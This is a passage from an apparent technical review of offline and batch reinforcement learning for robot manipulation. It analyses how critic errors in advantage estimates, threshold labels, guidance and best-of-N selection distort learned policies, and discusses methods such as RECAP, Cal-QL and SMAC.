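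Engineers can collect rare states on purpose only if they know which states to create. Liufu and colleagues restrict their claims to the kinds of failure in their data and exclude severe occlusion, tool misuse and major perception errors. They also note that needing people to steer the real recoveries limits how far the approach can scale.

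## How a wrong score becomes a confident action

Policy extraction turns a critic's scores into a new policy. One wrong score can leave the policy almost unchanged or make the robot repeat a bad movement every time, depending on the size of the error, the number of other recordings of that state, and the extraction method.

### Two small errors and one wrong label

The advantage estimate in RECAP's improvement rounds subtracts the critic's value for the present state from its value one second later, so it contains the errors of both. Suppose a robot folds a sleeve crookedly in an episode limited to 10,000 steps. The shirt is worth −4,000 steps before the fold and −4,150 after it, so the true advantage is

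$$-50 - 4{,}150 + 4{,}000 = -200$$

The critic rates the state before the fold at −4,200, which is too low, and the state after it at −3,900, which is too high. Its estimate is

$$-50 - 3{,}900 + 4{,}200 = +250$$

Errors of 200 and 250 steps in opposite directions, each about 2% of the range, made a mistake look like progress. Errors in the same direction would have partly cancelled, as they do while a shirt keeps slipping. If each value estimate has a typical error of 100 steps, the difference between two estimates has a typical error of 141 steps when their errors are unrelated and 45 steps when the errors have a correlation of 0.9.

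How often the estimate gets the sign right depends on its correlation $\rho$ with the true advantage. If the true advantages and the noise both follow bell curves centred on zero, and the noise is independent of the truth, then

$$P(\text{correct sign}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma_A}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}}$$

Here $\sigma_A$ is the spread of the true advantages and $\sigma_\varepsilon$ is the spread of the noise. The sign is right 85% of the time if $\sigma_\varepsilon$ is half of $\sigma_A$, 75% if they are equal, and 60% if $\sigma_\varepsilon$ is three times $\sigma_A$, compared with 50% for guessing. During one second of ordinary movement, the true advantages of different actions differ little, so even a fairly accurate critic can get the sign right only slightly more than half the time.

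In *ALIGN*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) criticise this way of making labels on the same grounds. They argue that subtracting two predictions can amplify their noise, and that small errors near the threshold then flip labels.

A flipped label can change the robot's behaviour much more than the size of the error suggests. Suppose ten recordings show the shirt just before the fold, and only one contains the crooked fold. A policy that imitates all ten equally would fold crookedly 10% of the time. If the crooked fold gets a positive label and the other nine movements fall below the threshold, a policy that is always given the positive label when it acts should fold crookedly every time. If four of the other movements also got positive labels, it would do so 20% of the time. In practice the network also learns from similar states, which weakens the effect where such states are common.

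### What a strict threshold selects

Engineers often set the threshold by quota, so that a fixed share of the recorded actions gets a positive label. A strict quota favours the noisiest scores. Suppose the true advantages have a spread of 1 everywhere, and rare states make up 5% of the data. The critic's noise has a spread of 3 in the rare states and 0.5 in the common ones.

| | 40% quota | 10% quota |
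|---|---|---|
| Share of positive labels that go to rare states | 6% | 16% |
| Average true advantage of positive actions, common states | 0.87 | 1.62 |
| Average true advantage of positive actions, rare states | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Positive actions that are really worse than average, common states | 8% | under 0.1% |
| Positive actions that are really worse than average, rare states | 39% | 36% |

Scores in rare states are noisier, so more of them are extreme. When 10% of actions are labeled positive, rare states get three times their share of those labels. The critic's average advantage estimate for the positively labeled actions in rare states is 3.6, ten times the true value.

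The strict quota is still better overall in this example, because the average positive action has a true advantage of 1.42 instead of 0.83. It also lowers the share of positive labels that go to worse-than-average actions from 10% to 6%. But almost all of these mistakes are in the rare states, compared with about a quarter at the looser quota.

This kind of noise weakens the improvement but doesn't reverse it. Even in the rare states, 64% of the positive actions are better than average, compared with 50% if the policy imitated everything. This holds only if the errors are as likely to be too high as too low, and if each state has enough recordings for them to average out. The rescued near-drop didn't meet the first condition because people's rescues raised the value of the risky lift in every recording. A state reached in only three episodes has too few recordings to meet the second.

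An engineer who knew how noisy each score was could shrink it before applying the threshold. The right factors here are 0.8 for common states and 0.1 for rare ones. At the 10% quota, only about one positive label in 10,000 would then come from a rare state. This removes the noisy labels but leaves the policy with almost no examples of good actions in rare states, so its response to the positive label in those states would depend on what it learned elsewhere.

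Few teams have measured how accurate such labels are. Wang, Qiu and colleagues did so for two tasks, stacking bowls and hanging a key on a hook. For each task they set aside 250 recordings, including 100 with deliberate retries and 50 with deliberate failures. Annotators marked where each mistake began. The next 20 frames for a retry, or 30 for a failure, counted as negative, and all other frames counted as positive.

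Labels made in the style of π*0.6, from differences between values, reached a precision (the share of positive labels that are correct) of 98.1% on the bowls and 91.4% on the key. Their recall (the share of truly positive frames labeled positive) was 71.1% and 85.8%. The high precision is less reassuring than it looks because the negative stretches last a second or less, so a program that labeled every frame positive would probably also have had high precision.

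The recall figures also suggest that this version labelled most frames positive. If most frames are truly positive, a method that accepts only 30% of all frames cannot recover 71% of the positive ones. Wang, Qiu and colleagues refer to "the 30% rule" and probably set the threshold at the 30th percentile, which is one of the two conflicting descriptions in the π*0.6 paper. Their comparison may therefore be of little use for judging a policy trained with a strict quota.

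### Luck within the critic's window

A strict threshold can select bad actions even if every value estimate is exact, because each advantage estimate comes from a single recording and includes any luck in the steps between the two states.

Suppose a robot can put a folded shirt on the stack in two ways. Careful placement takes six seconds and works 95% of the time. Tossing the shirt takes two seconds and works half the time. Failure counts as −100 seconds, and the recordings contain both movements equally often. The average return is −10.7 for placing and −51 for tossing, so the state is worth about −30.9. If the look-ahead covers the whole movement, the estimates are:

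| What happened | Share of recordings | Return | Estimated advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The toss lands | 25% | −2 | +28.9 |
| The placement works | 47.5% | −6 | +24.9 |
| Either movement fails | 27.5% | −100 | −69.1 |

The true advantages are about −20 for the toss and +20 for the placement. With a threshold of 0, tosses make up 34% of the positive labels, and a policy trained on them succeeds 80% of the time. That is better than the 72.5% success rate in the recordings but well below the 95% that always placing carefully would give. With a quota of 25%, only the successful tosses get a positive label. The policy then always tosses and succeeds half the time, which is worse than imitating all the recordings.

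The result is consistent with the proof by Frans and colleagues, which assumes true advantages. Only luck within the window affects the label. If the shirt lands well but slides off the stack a minute later, the slide does not affect the label, because the value at the end of the window already averages over that risk. A longer window includes more luck, and the whole-episode estimate that RECAP uses in pre-training includes all of it.

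An action-value critic, such as the one in implicit Q-learning, would give the toss its true score of −20 if it were trained on enough tosses.

Training a policy on outcomes alone has the same weakness. Amin and colleagues describe their approach as closely related to methods that condition a policy on some function of how the episode turned out. Among these they cite a 2022 paper by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, *When Does Return-Conditioned Supervised Learning Work for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* Bayes' rule gives part of the answer:

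$$\pi(a \mid s, \text{success}) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)}$$

Conditioning a policy on success weights each action's frequency in the data by its success rate. In the shirt example, 34% of the successful recordings are tosses, so a policy conditioned on success still tosses 34% of the time. A policy conditioned on the fastest outcomes always tosses. This kind of training works well when the action largely determines the outcome but badly when luck does, and the more ambitious the target outcome, the more it selects for luck.

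*D&A* (2026), a method in which vision-language models score robot recordings, computes the advantage as $A(s_t, a_t) = G_t - V$, where $V$ is a single global baseline. It trains a π0.5 policy with this advantage as an extra input, following RECAP. The calculation avoids bootstrapping and its instability, but $V$ is the same in every state. If engineers labeled actions as positive whenever the advantage was above zero, every action in an easy state could get a positive label and the policy would imitate them all, while in a hard state, such as a near-drop, even the best action might never get one.

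### What each extraction method does with an error

To compare the methods, suppose a state has ten recorded movements that are all equally good. The critic rates nine of them correctly at 0 and overrates the tenth by 0.2. If each method reached its ideal policy exactly, the robot would choose the overrated movement this often:

| Method | Probability of the overrated movement |
|---|---|
| Imitating all recordings equally | 10% |
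| Exponential weights, temperature 0.5 | 14% |
| Exponential weights, temperature 0.1 | 45% |
| Yes/no label, all ten above the threshold | 10% |
| Yes/no label, only the overrated one above it | 100% |
| Best-scored of 4 sampled movements | 34% |
| Best-scored of 32 sampled movements | 97% |

#### Exponential weights

Advantage-weighted regression weights each recording by $\exp(A/\text{temperature})$, where $A$ is the estimated advantage. At a temperature of 0.1, overestimating $A$ by 0.2 multiplies the weight by $e^2 \approx 7.4$, and overestimating it by 0.4 multiplies the weight by 55. A higher temperature reduces the effect of errors and of real differences in advantage equally.

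These weights can also leave most of the data with little influence on training. If all actions were equally good and the critic's errors had a standard deviation of 0.2, then at a temperature of 0.1 the 1% of recordings that the critic overestimated most would carry 37% of the total weight, purely because of noise. In simulation, Frans and colleagues found that weighted regression produced very uneven gradients within a training batch, whereas training with a label gave every example a similar influence. ALOE limits this unevenness by clipping its weights.

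#### Yes/no labels

A yes/no label caps the influence of any one recording, so no single error can dominate training across the whole dataset. An action that the critic overrates by 2 counts as one positive example, just like an action that it overrates by 0.2.

The cap may give no protection within a single state. The label there is all or nothing, as the table shows, and a small error can determine which side of the threshold an action falls on.

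The label also omits the uncertainty in the critic's estimate. Suppose two actions each have an estimated advantage of +0.1, one with a typical error of 0.05 and the other with a typical error of 0.5. With no other information, the chance that the action is better than average is 98% for the first and 58% for the second. Both get the same label, so the policy learns to reproduce both with equal confidence.

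#### Guidance

Guidance strengthens the label when the robot runs. The software compares the policy's output with and without the positive label and exaggerates the difference by a factor $\beta$. For an action that makes up 20% of the recordings in a state but 40% of the positive ones, the formula from the section on π*0.6 gives:

| $\beta$ | Probability of the action |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 64% |
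| 2.5 | 74% |

The calculation treats all other actions as one group and assumes that noise or luck sometimes gives the same action a positive label and sometimes a negative one. If each action always got the same label, $\beta$ would not change the ideal policy, so guidance has its strongest effect where the labels are inconsistent.

Chance can easily produce such shares. With ten recordings, they arise when both recordings of the action and three of the other eight get positive labels. If the labels were coin flips, both recordings of the action would be positive a quarter of the time. With these shares and $\beta = 2.5$, the robot would choose the action in three of four attempts, although the data contain no evidence that it is better.

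Frans and colleagues, who tested their method only in simulation, found that performance rose with the guidance weight up to a point, after which the policies diverged. Amin and colleagues saw overly aggressive motions at high guidance weights, so they rely mainly on the threshold and add only moderate guidance, with $\beta$ between 1.5 and 2.5.

#### Choosing among sampled actions

A critic can also score the policy's proposed actions while the robot runs. Giridhar and colleagues use the scores to average the proposals, but in the simpler best-of-$N$ method the robot executes the highest-scoring one. Amin and colleagues cite *Steering Your Generalists*, by Nakamoto and colleagues, among the methods that select or refine the actions a VLA proposes.

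The more proposals the critic compares, the more likely it is that at least one is badly overrated. If 2% of proposals are badly overrated, the chance of getting at least one is 8% with four proposals, 48% with 32 and 73% with 64. When one is present, a robot that always takes the highest-scoring proposal will usually execute it.

Simulated results fit this account but do not prove it. Zhou and Levine (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, compared the best-of-$N$ method with their own, which trains a policy on advantage labels. On 20 tasks with data recorded from scripted behaviour with random goals, the best-of-$N$ method slightly beat theirs when $N$ was large. On six tasks with data recorded from near-expert policies, their method was clearly better even at large $N$. Zhou and Levine note that extrapolation errors are harder to avoid with near-expert data, but they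 do not test whether the best-of-$N$ method did worse because it picked overrated actions.

This approach has the practical advantage of keeping errors in the critic, so correcting the critic changes the robot's behaviour at once. Errors that enter through weights or labels become part of the policy, which engineers must then retrain to remove them.

### How strongly the label changes the movement

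The probabilities above assume that the policy fully follows its label. Zhou and Levine found that ordinary advantage-conditioned policies often do not. On 20 simulated tasks, raising the requested advantage from the 10th to the 90th percentile for a state moved the action less than half as much as changing only the random noise from which the policy generates actions. Replacing the true advantages with random ones also left the training gradient almost unchanged, so the networks were learning to ignore the label.

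They attribute part of this to the data, which usually contain only one action for each exact state, so the network gets little direct evidence of how the action should change when the label does.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues report a similar weakness in VLAs that read the label as text, as π*0.6 does. The text passes through the large language part of the network before it reaches the part that generates movements. They compared this with feeding the label directly into every layer of the movement generator. Each policy trained on 100 clean demonstrations and 100 recordings with deliberate retries, except where the table says otherwise, and they tested each one 30 times per task:

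| Training | Bowl stacking | Key hanging |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, clean demonstrations only | 46.7% | 6.7% |
| Imitation, all recordings | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| Labels from value differences, as text | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| Labels from a direct classifier, as text | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| Labels from a direct classifier, fed into every layer | 90.0% | 56.7% |

On the bowls, labels from value differences did no better than imitating the same data without labels, but they helped on the key. A stronger input gave gains of 20 and 17 points, both in the same direction, but with 30 trials per setting neither is conclusive on its own. Wang, Qiu and colleagues say the figures do not establish that better labels and a stronger input each improve success independently.

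A policy that hardly responds to its label is protected from the critic's errors but also gains little from the critic. Strengthening the response should make wrong labels matter more. Neither group tested this by adding known errors to the labels, so it remains unclear how much label noise a strongly conditioned policy can tolerate.

### Three-level and continuous labels

If a yes/no label discards too much, an obvious remedy is a label with more levels. Wang, Qiu and colleagues tried three, for forward progress, standstill and backward movement. The three-level label did worse in all four comparisons:

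| Label | Bowls, as text | Bowls, every layer | Key, as text | Key, every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 70.0% | 90.0% | 40.0% | 56.7% |
| Three levels | 66.7% | 86.7% | 20.0% | 33.3% |

The difference is one trial out of 30 in each comparison on the bowls, but six and seven trials on the key, which is harder to dismiss. The experiment cannot show whether the third level was ambiguous or the policy could not use it. All the labels come from the same measure of progress over time, so the result does not apply to labels that express how good an action is.

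Unlike a value critic, their classifier never subtracts two uncertain values. It takes two images from the same recording and predicts directly whether the later one is well ahead. During training, a pair counts as positive if the second image comes more than 30 frames after the first in a clean demonstration. On the held-out recordings, this raised recall from 71.1% to 79.2% on the bowls and from 85.8% to 89.1% on the key. Precision fell slightly on both tasks, so the classifier found more of the useful movements, but a slightly larger share of its positive labels were wrong. Such errors teach a policy to repeat mistakes. The classifier trained on successful demonstrations without deliberate mistakes, so it had no direct examples of failure.

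Zhou and Levine go further and give the policy the advantage itself as a number. They argue that a yes/no label discards information about how good an action is. Simply requesting a high number works poorly, because the policy learns to match the requested advantage, which discourages actions that are even better. A request above anything in the data can also produce bad actions. Their method instead asks the policy for its output at a high label $y_+$ and at a low label $y_-$, and adds the difference to the output of an ordinary imitation policy:

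$$v = v_{\text{ref}} + w\,\big(v_\theta(y_+) - v_\theta(y_-)\big)$$

Here $v$ is the direction in which the policy moves random noise towards an action, $v_\theta$ is the part that depends on the label, and $w$ sets the strength. In theory this samples from the recorded policy weighted by $\exp(A/\text{temperature})$, which is also the target of advantage-weighted regression. On 26 simulated tasks, it outperformed the yes/no version by Frans and colleagues when both used the same critic.

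Since the target is exponential again, the size of an error matters again too. Two choices in the method affect how much:

- The software adds random noise to every label, which softens it. But the noise has the same size for every action, so the label is no softer where the critic is uncertain.
- It rescales the advantages within each state to a common spread. A rare state with wildly noisy scores then no longer dominates the high labels. However, if the actions in a state are equally good and the scores differ only through noise, the rescaling makes that noise look like a real difference.

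Rescaling within states worked better in their experiments than rescaling across a batch or the whole dataset. Zhou and Levine leave open how to make extraction robust to noisy advantages. A natural next step would be to soften the label where several critics disagree, but none of these methods does so. The proof by Frans and colleagues would not directly cover this change, because the proof requires the weight to depend only on the advantage.

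### Does the policy only repeat recorded actions?

There is a good argument that these estimation errors are not very dangerous, because weighted regression, advantage conditioning and the policy update that Yang and colleagues use in ALOE only imitate recorded actions. Early offline experiments failed because agents switched to actions the data did not contain, and these methods remove that problem.

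However, a fleet's recordings include drops, collisions and spills, so recorded actions can be harmful. The selection can turn a movement that made up 10% of the recordings into one the robot makes every time. A state-value critic with the errors described above can cause this without scoring any unrecorded actions.

Some extraction methods also produce actions outside the recordings. Suppose robots gripped a shirt 10 mm from its edge on average, and 12 mm on average in the recordings with a positive label, with a spread of 1.5 mm in both cases. If the distances follow bell curves, guidance with $\beta = 2.5$ moves the average grip to

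$$10 + 2.5 \times (12 - 10) = 15 \text{ mm}$$

That is more than three standard deviations from the average recorded grip, so almost no recording shows what happens there. If the 2 mm difference came from noisy labels, the robot would grip the cloth in an untested place for no reason. Amin and colleagues similarly attribute the aggressive motions to pushing actions towards the edge of what the policy has learned.

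Zhou and Levine's training method deliberately gives up the protection of scoring only recorded actions. For each recorded state, it samples several additional actions from the imitation policy and scores them with the critic, so that the network learns how the action should change with the label. Performance improved with up to about seven additional actions, then levelled off. Most of these actions should resemble recorded ones, because an imitation policy proposes them. But no robot has executed them in that state, so their labels again depend on how well the critic extrapolates.

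## What repeated rounds of collection correct, and what they do not

When engineers deploy a policy trained on wrong labels, its next episodes can reveal the error. In the invented collar example, one robot gripped a shirt loosely, half-dropped it and caught it by luck, so the critic rated the loose grip above the firm one. The loose grip actually succeeds 20% of the time and the firm grip 80%. In the worst case, the retrained policy grips loosely in all 300 episodes of the next round. About 60 succeed, and people mark the other 240 or so as failures.

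Engineers then refit the critic on all 400 recordings. The half-dropped shirt now has a value of about 0.20 instead of 1, and the state before the grip has a value of 0.35. The loose grip has an advantage of −0.15 and the firm grip +0.45, so the next policy returns to the firm grip. The correction took one round at a 20% success rate. Far fewer attempts would have been enough, because the half-dropped shirt's value would have fallen to about 0.23 after 30 loose grips.

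When a policy tries an action it has overrated, the new data corrects the estimate, an effect Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020) call corrective feedback in *DisCor*. Underrated actions do not benefit from it. They receive a negative label, the new policy avoids them, and the next round contains few attempts that could correct the estimate. Amin and colleagues describe exploration in RECAP as largely greedy, with new solutions coming only from randomness in the policy and from human corrections.

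### Errors that later rounds miss

The loose grip produces its own evidence because the policy uses it in every episode. A wrong score in a state that the robot reaches only by accident does not. If the robot meets a state once in 500 episodes, it meets it on average 0.6 times in a round of 300, and the chance of not meeting it at all is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{500}\right)^{300} \approx 0.55$$

Several visits are usually necessary to tell a skill from a fluke, and these take many rounds to collect:

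| Rounds of 300 episodes | Average visits | Chance of no visit | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 55% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 30% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 3 | 5% | 18% |
| 10 | 6 | 0.2% | 71% |

Amin and colleagues ran one or two rounds of collection per task. If a state occurs about once in 500 episodes, a fleet that then runs 10,000 episodes would meet it about 20 times and could repeat the same bad movement each time.

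With a bootstrapped critic, uncorrected errors in the values of rare states also distort the values of common ones. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a tree of seven states, in which each episode starts at the root, branches left or right twice and earns its reward at one of four end points. The robot visits each end point less often than the root, but the root's target depends on the end points' values. While those values are wrong, more visits to the root only fit the critic more closely to a wrong target.

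In one study's experiments on small problems, the algorithm received every possible transition, and only the weight of each transition varied. For long stretches of training, the error tended to grow in the states that the policy visited most, which missing data cannot explain. In a one-step problem with true values as targets, visits reduced the error until training converged. The study's remedy gives less weight to transitions whose targets are probably wrong. On simulated manipulation tasks, the study reports a final success rate 50% higher than that of a standard algorithm. A critic fitted to recorded returns avoids this problem.

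A person who steps in removes the failure that would have corrected the critic. In the example of the slipping shirt, rescues in half of the episodes raised the near-drop's value from −0.86 to −0.58, so the critic preferred the risky lift. The next policy lifts at once more often, and the operators rescue it again. If they have learned to expect the slip and now save four shirts in five, the new recordings average

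$$0.8 \times (-0.3) + 0.2 \times (-0.86) \approx -0.41$$

The risky lift then looks even better than before.

Outcome labels miss some kinds of harm. For example, yanking a shirt off a pile might save a second but stretch the collar, and the rater would see only a neat fold. Suppose yanks make up 10% of the recorded movements in that state and all of them rank in the top 40% by estimated advantage. A policy trained to imitate that top 40% will yank 25% of the time. Applying the same cutoff to its new episodes raises the share to 63%, and another round raises it to 100%. This calculation ignores older data, which would slow the growth. Repeated rounds work because good movements become more common in the same way.

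New data also cannot fix a scoring rule that rewards luck. In the example of tossing a shirt onto the stack, a strict quota gave positive labels only to tosses that landed. Another round made up entirely of tosses lowers the value of the state, but landed tosses still rank first because they take two seconds and a successful placement takes six. The policy keeps tossing, and half its tosses still fail, despite hundreds of marked failures.

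Old recordings can also outweigh new ones. Suppose a grip worked in 80% of 1,000 early attempts, but the gripper's rubber pads have since worn down and it now works 20% of the time. An alternative grip works 60% of the time. If the critic averages all the attempts, the robot must try the worn grip another 500 times before its estimated value falls to the alternative's 0.6. At one attempt per episode, that takes almost two rounds of 300 episodes.

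### A test of the loop over many rounds

In *What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?* (2025), Dong, Mirchandani and colleagues studied which parts of the loop of data collection and training produce improvement. The six simulated tasks included lifting an object, stacking and turning a pen in a robot hand. For each task, they started with a policy that was trained on 3 to 100 demonstrations and scored between 30% and 65%. The robot then ran for 10 to 20 rounds, usually of 200 episodes each. After every round, they refitted the critic and the policy on all the data collected so far.

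They varied three factors:

- The learning method was imitation of all episodes, imitation of successes only, or implicit Q-learning.
- The extraction method was either advantage-weighted regression or best-of-$N$, with 64 actions sampled from an imitation policy.
- The policy was either a Gaussian, which spreads its actions around a single average, or a diffusion model, which can represent several distinct ways of doing the task.

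Policies that imitated every episode did worst on all six tasks, because they also copied their own failures. Those that imitated only successes improved at first but often levelled off early. Policies with a critic tended to do significantly better, and on all but one task they gained clearly from larger rounds. After training with a critic, successful episodes also covered more varied positions of the robot's hand. Diffusion policies outperformed Gaussian ones, even when both used best-of-$N$.

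The result on extraction is more surprising. Weighted regression gave the better starting policy on nearly every task, but the rounds of practice did not improve it on any task. Best-of-$N$ started lower but ended much higher. Dong and colleagues suggest that a policy trained on the critic's signal adapts poorly when new data shift the distribution of actions. Another possible reason is that best-of-$N$ uses the refitted critic at every decision, and each round tested its choices in 200 new episodes.

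Dong and colleagues' finding probably does not extend to every method that trains the policy on scores. In Yang and colleagues' experiments with ALOE, weighted regression improved over several rounds, but the data included human corrections that could supply good actions. π*0.6 improved over two rounds with advantage labels, which Dong and colleagues did not test.

They also tried their best combination on a real arm that had to hang a roll of tape on a hook. Starting from five demonstrations, three rounds of 30 episodes raised the success rate by 30%. Imitating only the successes did not improve it. The worst result came from training the critic on 90 new episodes while the policy learned only from the five demonstrations. In *Beyond Imitation*, Giridhar and colleagues did improve a robot by training only the critic, but their frozen policy was a large VLA. A policy trained on five demonstrations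 probably proposes too few different movements for a critic to choose from.

The experiments leave the blind spots largely untested. Dong and colleagues measured overall scores, not the critic's errors, and no one took over during an episode. On the real robot, a script detected success from the colour of a pixel above the hook. They checked that the script was almost always right about whether the tape was hanging there, but it would also have counted an episode as a success if the robot had bent the hook.

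### Why a pessimistic critic can make practice start badly

Performance often drops when live practice begins, and *Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) traced this to pessimism. The penalty in conservative Q-learning (CQL) can push the values of good actions far below their true returns. This does little harm while every value is too low, but in live practice the robot observes real returns for new actions, and worse actions can then look better than the good ones.

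Suppose the policy's usual grip has a true value of 0.8, but the pessimistic critic estimates it at 0.3. The robot then tries a clumsy grip with a true value of 0.5. Once the critic learns this value from the robot's attempts, the clumsy grip looks better than the usual one. The policy switches to it and gets worse, and it recovers only after the critic has also corrected its estimate of the usual grip. When Nakamoto and colleagues tracked a policy trained with CQL, its performance recovered while the critic's values rose to their true range.

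Their method, calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL), sets a floor under the pessimism. It calls a critic calibrated if its average value for the new policy's actions is at least the true value $V^\mu(s)$ of some reference policy, usually the behaviour policy. The penalty in CQL changes in one place:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[\max\big(Q(s,a),\, V^\mu(s)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\beta}\big[Q(s,a)\big]$$

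Once $Q$ falls below $V^\mu$, the maximum no longer depends on $Q$, so the penalty stops lowering it. If the reference value in the example is 0.6, the usual grip keeps a value of about 0.6 or more, and the clumsy grip at 0.5 no longer looks better. A new grip with a value of 0.7 could still mislead the policy, but the loss would be much smaller.

Nakamoto and colleagues tested the method on 11 simulated tasks. They also measured regret, the policy's total shortfall from the best possible score during practice, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

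| Method | Average score before practice | After practice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 50 | 69 | 0.38 |
| Calibrated Q-learning | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |

During online training, the score of conservative Q-learning (CQL) on a pen-turning task fell from 55 to 13, while that of Cal-QL rose from 79 to 99. The advantage of Cal-QL depended on the earlier data. In a maze, the two methods performed alike when the recordings were varied, but CQL dropped and did not recover when they came from a scripted controller that always took the same route. A fleet's data may be more like the scripted recordings, because it has many episodes but few different actions in each state.

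The floor can be too high in rare states. Nakamoto and colleagues usually take $V^\mu$ directly from the recorded return, so a single lucky catch sets the floor at the value of a success, and the penalty cannot lower the estimate below that. They found that replacing the recorded return with a fitted network made little difference in a simulated kitchen, but the network can also memorise a rare episode.

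De Lara and Shkurti argue that the scale of the values is not the whole problem. In their experiments, Cal-QL still dropped in three of the four environments where they used it, even though they mixed old and new data and collected 5,000 steps with the offline policy first. Their method, score-matched actor-critic (SMAC), controls the critic's slope, meaning how its value changes as the action changes. Alongside the usual bootstrapped training, it minimises

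$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\lVert \nabla_a Q(s,a) - \alpha(s)\, \nabla_a \log \pi_\beta(a \mid s) \big\rVert^2\Big]$$

The second gradient, called the score, points towards actions that are more common in the recordings. A diffusion model estimates it, conditioned on the episode being successful. The factor $\alpha(s)$ is a learned scale for each state. If the robot grips a shirt about 10 mm from its edge in most successful recordings, the critic's value must fall as the grip moves away in either direction. A policy that follows the slope of this value then moves back towards grips that robots have tried. The slope and the score also match at the solution of soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm that de Lara and Shkurti used for most of the live practice, so practice has less to undo.

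Regret during practice with SAC, averaged over six environments, was 0.03 for SMAC, 0.45 for Cal-QL or CQL, and 0.47 for implicit Q-learning. These scores are scaled so that the best method in each environment gets 0 and the worst gets 1. SMAC had the lowest regret in four environments, by 34% to 58%, and ranked second and third in the other two. When practice used a variant of SAC that also imitates the data, SMAC's performance declined over time in two environments. SMAC's offline training took about three times as long as that of implicit Q-learning.

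These drops mainly concern systems whose policy follows the critic's gradient, as in *Learning while Deploying* but not in RECAP.

### What to carry from one round to the next

RECAP keeps the old recordings but restarts both networks from the pre-trained checkpoint in every round. Restarting helps, for example, when an earlier label was wrong. Once the refitted critic gives the loose grip a negative label, a policy that starts from the checkpoint has never learned the old positive one. Amin and colleagues do not measure how much restarting reduces drift, and they add that continuing from the last model might also work.

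The mistake still affects the data. After the bad round, the recordings contain 301 loose grips and 99 firm ones. If the new critic mislabels 10% of each, about 30 loose grips and 89 firm grips get positive labels, and the policy grips loosely 25% of the time. With the original 100 recordings, the same error rate would have made it grip loosely only 0.1% of the time. Engineers could train the critic on all the failures and limit how many the policy trains on.

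Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, studied the opposite choice, keeping the weights and discarding the old data. They first took systems trained offline and continued training them in a simulated kitchen without any old data. CQL and implicit Q-learning fell to nearly 0% success and did not recover. They then trained Cal-QL with old data making up 0%, 5%, 10% or 25% of each batch. The critic fitted the new data well at every share, but its errors on the old data grew as that share shrank.

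The team attributes the collapse to a downward spiral. New episodes lead to unfamiliar actions, which the pessimistic critic rates very low, and bootstrapping spreads these low values to the states the robot now visits. Keeping the old data prevented the collapse but slowed later improvement.

Zhou and colleagues let the offline policy collect 5,000 steps without changing, then continued training with an ordinary online algorithm that has no pessimism. On a real arm inserting pegs, this raised success from 13 to 20 out of 20 attempts after 18 minutes, including 11 minutes of collecting data with the unchanged policy. The comparison method, which learned from scratch with access to the old data, had not succeeded once after 50 minutes. The test covered only one task, with a separate learning process on a single robot. The frozen phase resembles a RECAP round, where the policy also stays fixed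 during data collection. It worked better than using the same amount of old data, so having recent data from the current policy seems to matter more than the amount.

Both approaches still depend on how many failures people allow. Operators who watch every episode prevent damage, but they also hide the outcomes that the critic needs. Operators may also become less useful as a policy speeds up. Amin and colleagues found it hard to give corrections when the robot handled T-shirts and shorts because it moved almost as fast as the expert.

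Running a third of each round without human intervention would give the critic 100 episodes of the robot acting alone, enough to expose a mistake that occurs in most attempts. A state that occurs once in 500 episodes would appear only 0.2 times on average in those 100. Setting up such rare states by hand is faster. An operator can stage a half-dropped shirt 20 times in an afternoon and let the robot finish alone, while ordinary practice would take about 10,000 episodes to produce as many attempts.

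## How to test a critic before its scores are used

An operator can test the critic by staging a half-dropped shirt 20 times, letting the robot finish alone, and comparing the results with the value the critic had already estimated for that state. The attempts also produce new training data. Few teams run such tests. Xia, Ren and colleagues (2026) note in *Robo-ValueRL* that robot teams mainly report the final policy's success and do not examine whether the critic's values capture progress or the quality of actions.

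Engineers can measure the final success rate only after they have trained a policy on the critic's scores, and it does not isolate the critic's errors. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that score how far a robot has got with a task, points out that a better policy does not prove that the scores were accurate. Exploration, the policy's design and the way people reset the scene also affect the result.

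### Five measures on annotated recordings

Xia and colleagues set out to measure a critic and then check whether the measurements predict the policy's success. They used 240 hours of mixed-quality demonstrations and more than 3,000 episodes from later practice. In one task, a robot picks up a circuit board, turns it and inserts a chip into a slot with millimetre precision. In the other, it takes apart randomly placed blocks and sorts them onto plates of matching colour.

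The system resembles RECAP. The critic learns from recorded outcomes, with a target that is 1 at the end of a successful episode and 1/5,000 lower for each remaining step. Failed episodes get a further penalty. The software labels each action's quality low, medium or high by how much the critic's value changes over the following frames. The policy receives this label as text, and it is always set to high when the robot runs.

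The measures need recordings in which people have marked the stages of the task and the stretches where something went wrong:

- Stage ordering takes the critic's value at the middle of each stage. It is the share of neighbouring stages in which the later one has the higher value.
- The bump ratio is the share of steps in successful episodes at which the value falls by more than a small tolerance.
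- The bump magnitude is the average size of these falls per step, counting steps without a fall as zero.
- Error sensitivity and error slope describe how the value reacts to a marked mistake.

For the last two, the software works out where the value would have gone if progress had continued as before the mistake. The deficit at step $i$ is

$$\delta_i = \hat v_i^{\text{ref}} - \tilde v_i$$

where $\hat v_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the value under normal progress and $\tilde v_i$ is the critic's smoothed value. Sensitivity is the largest deficit during the mistake, and slope is the rate at which the deficit grows.

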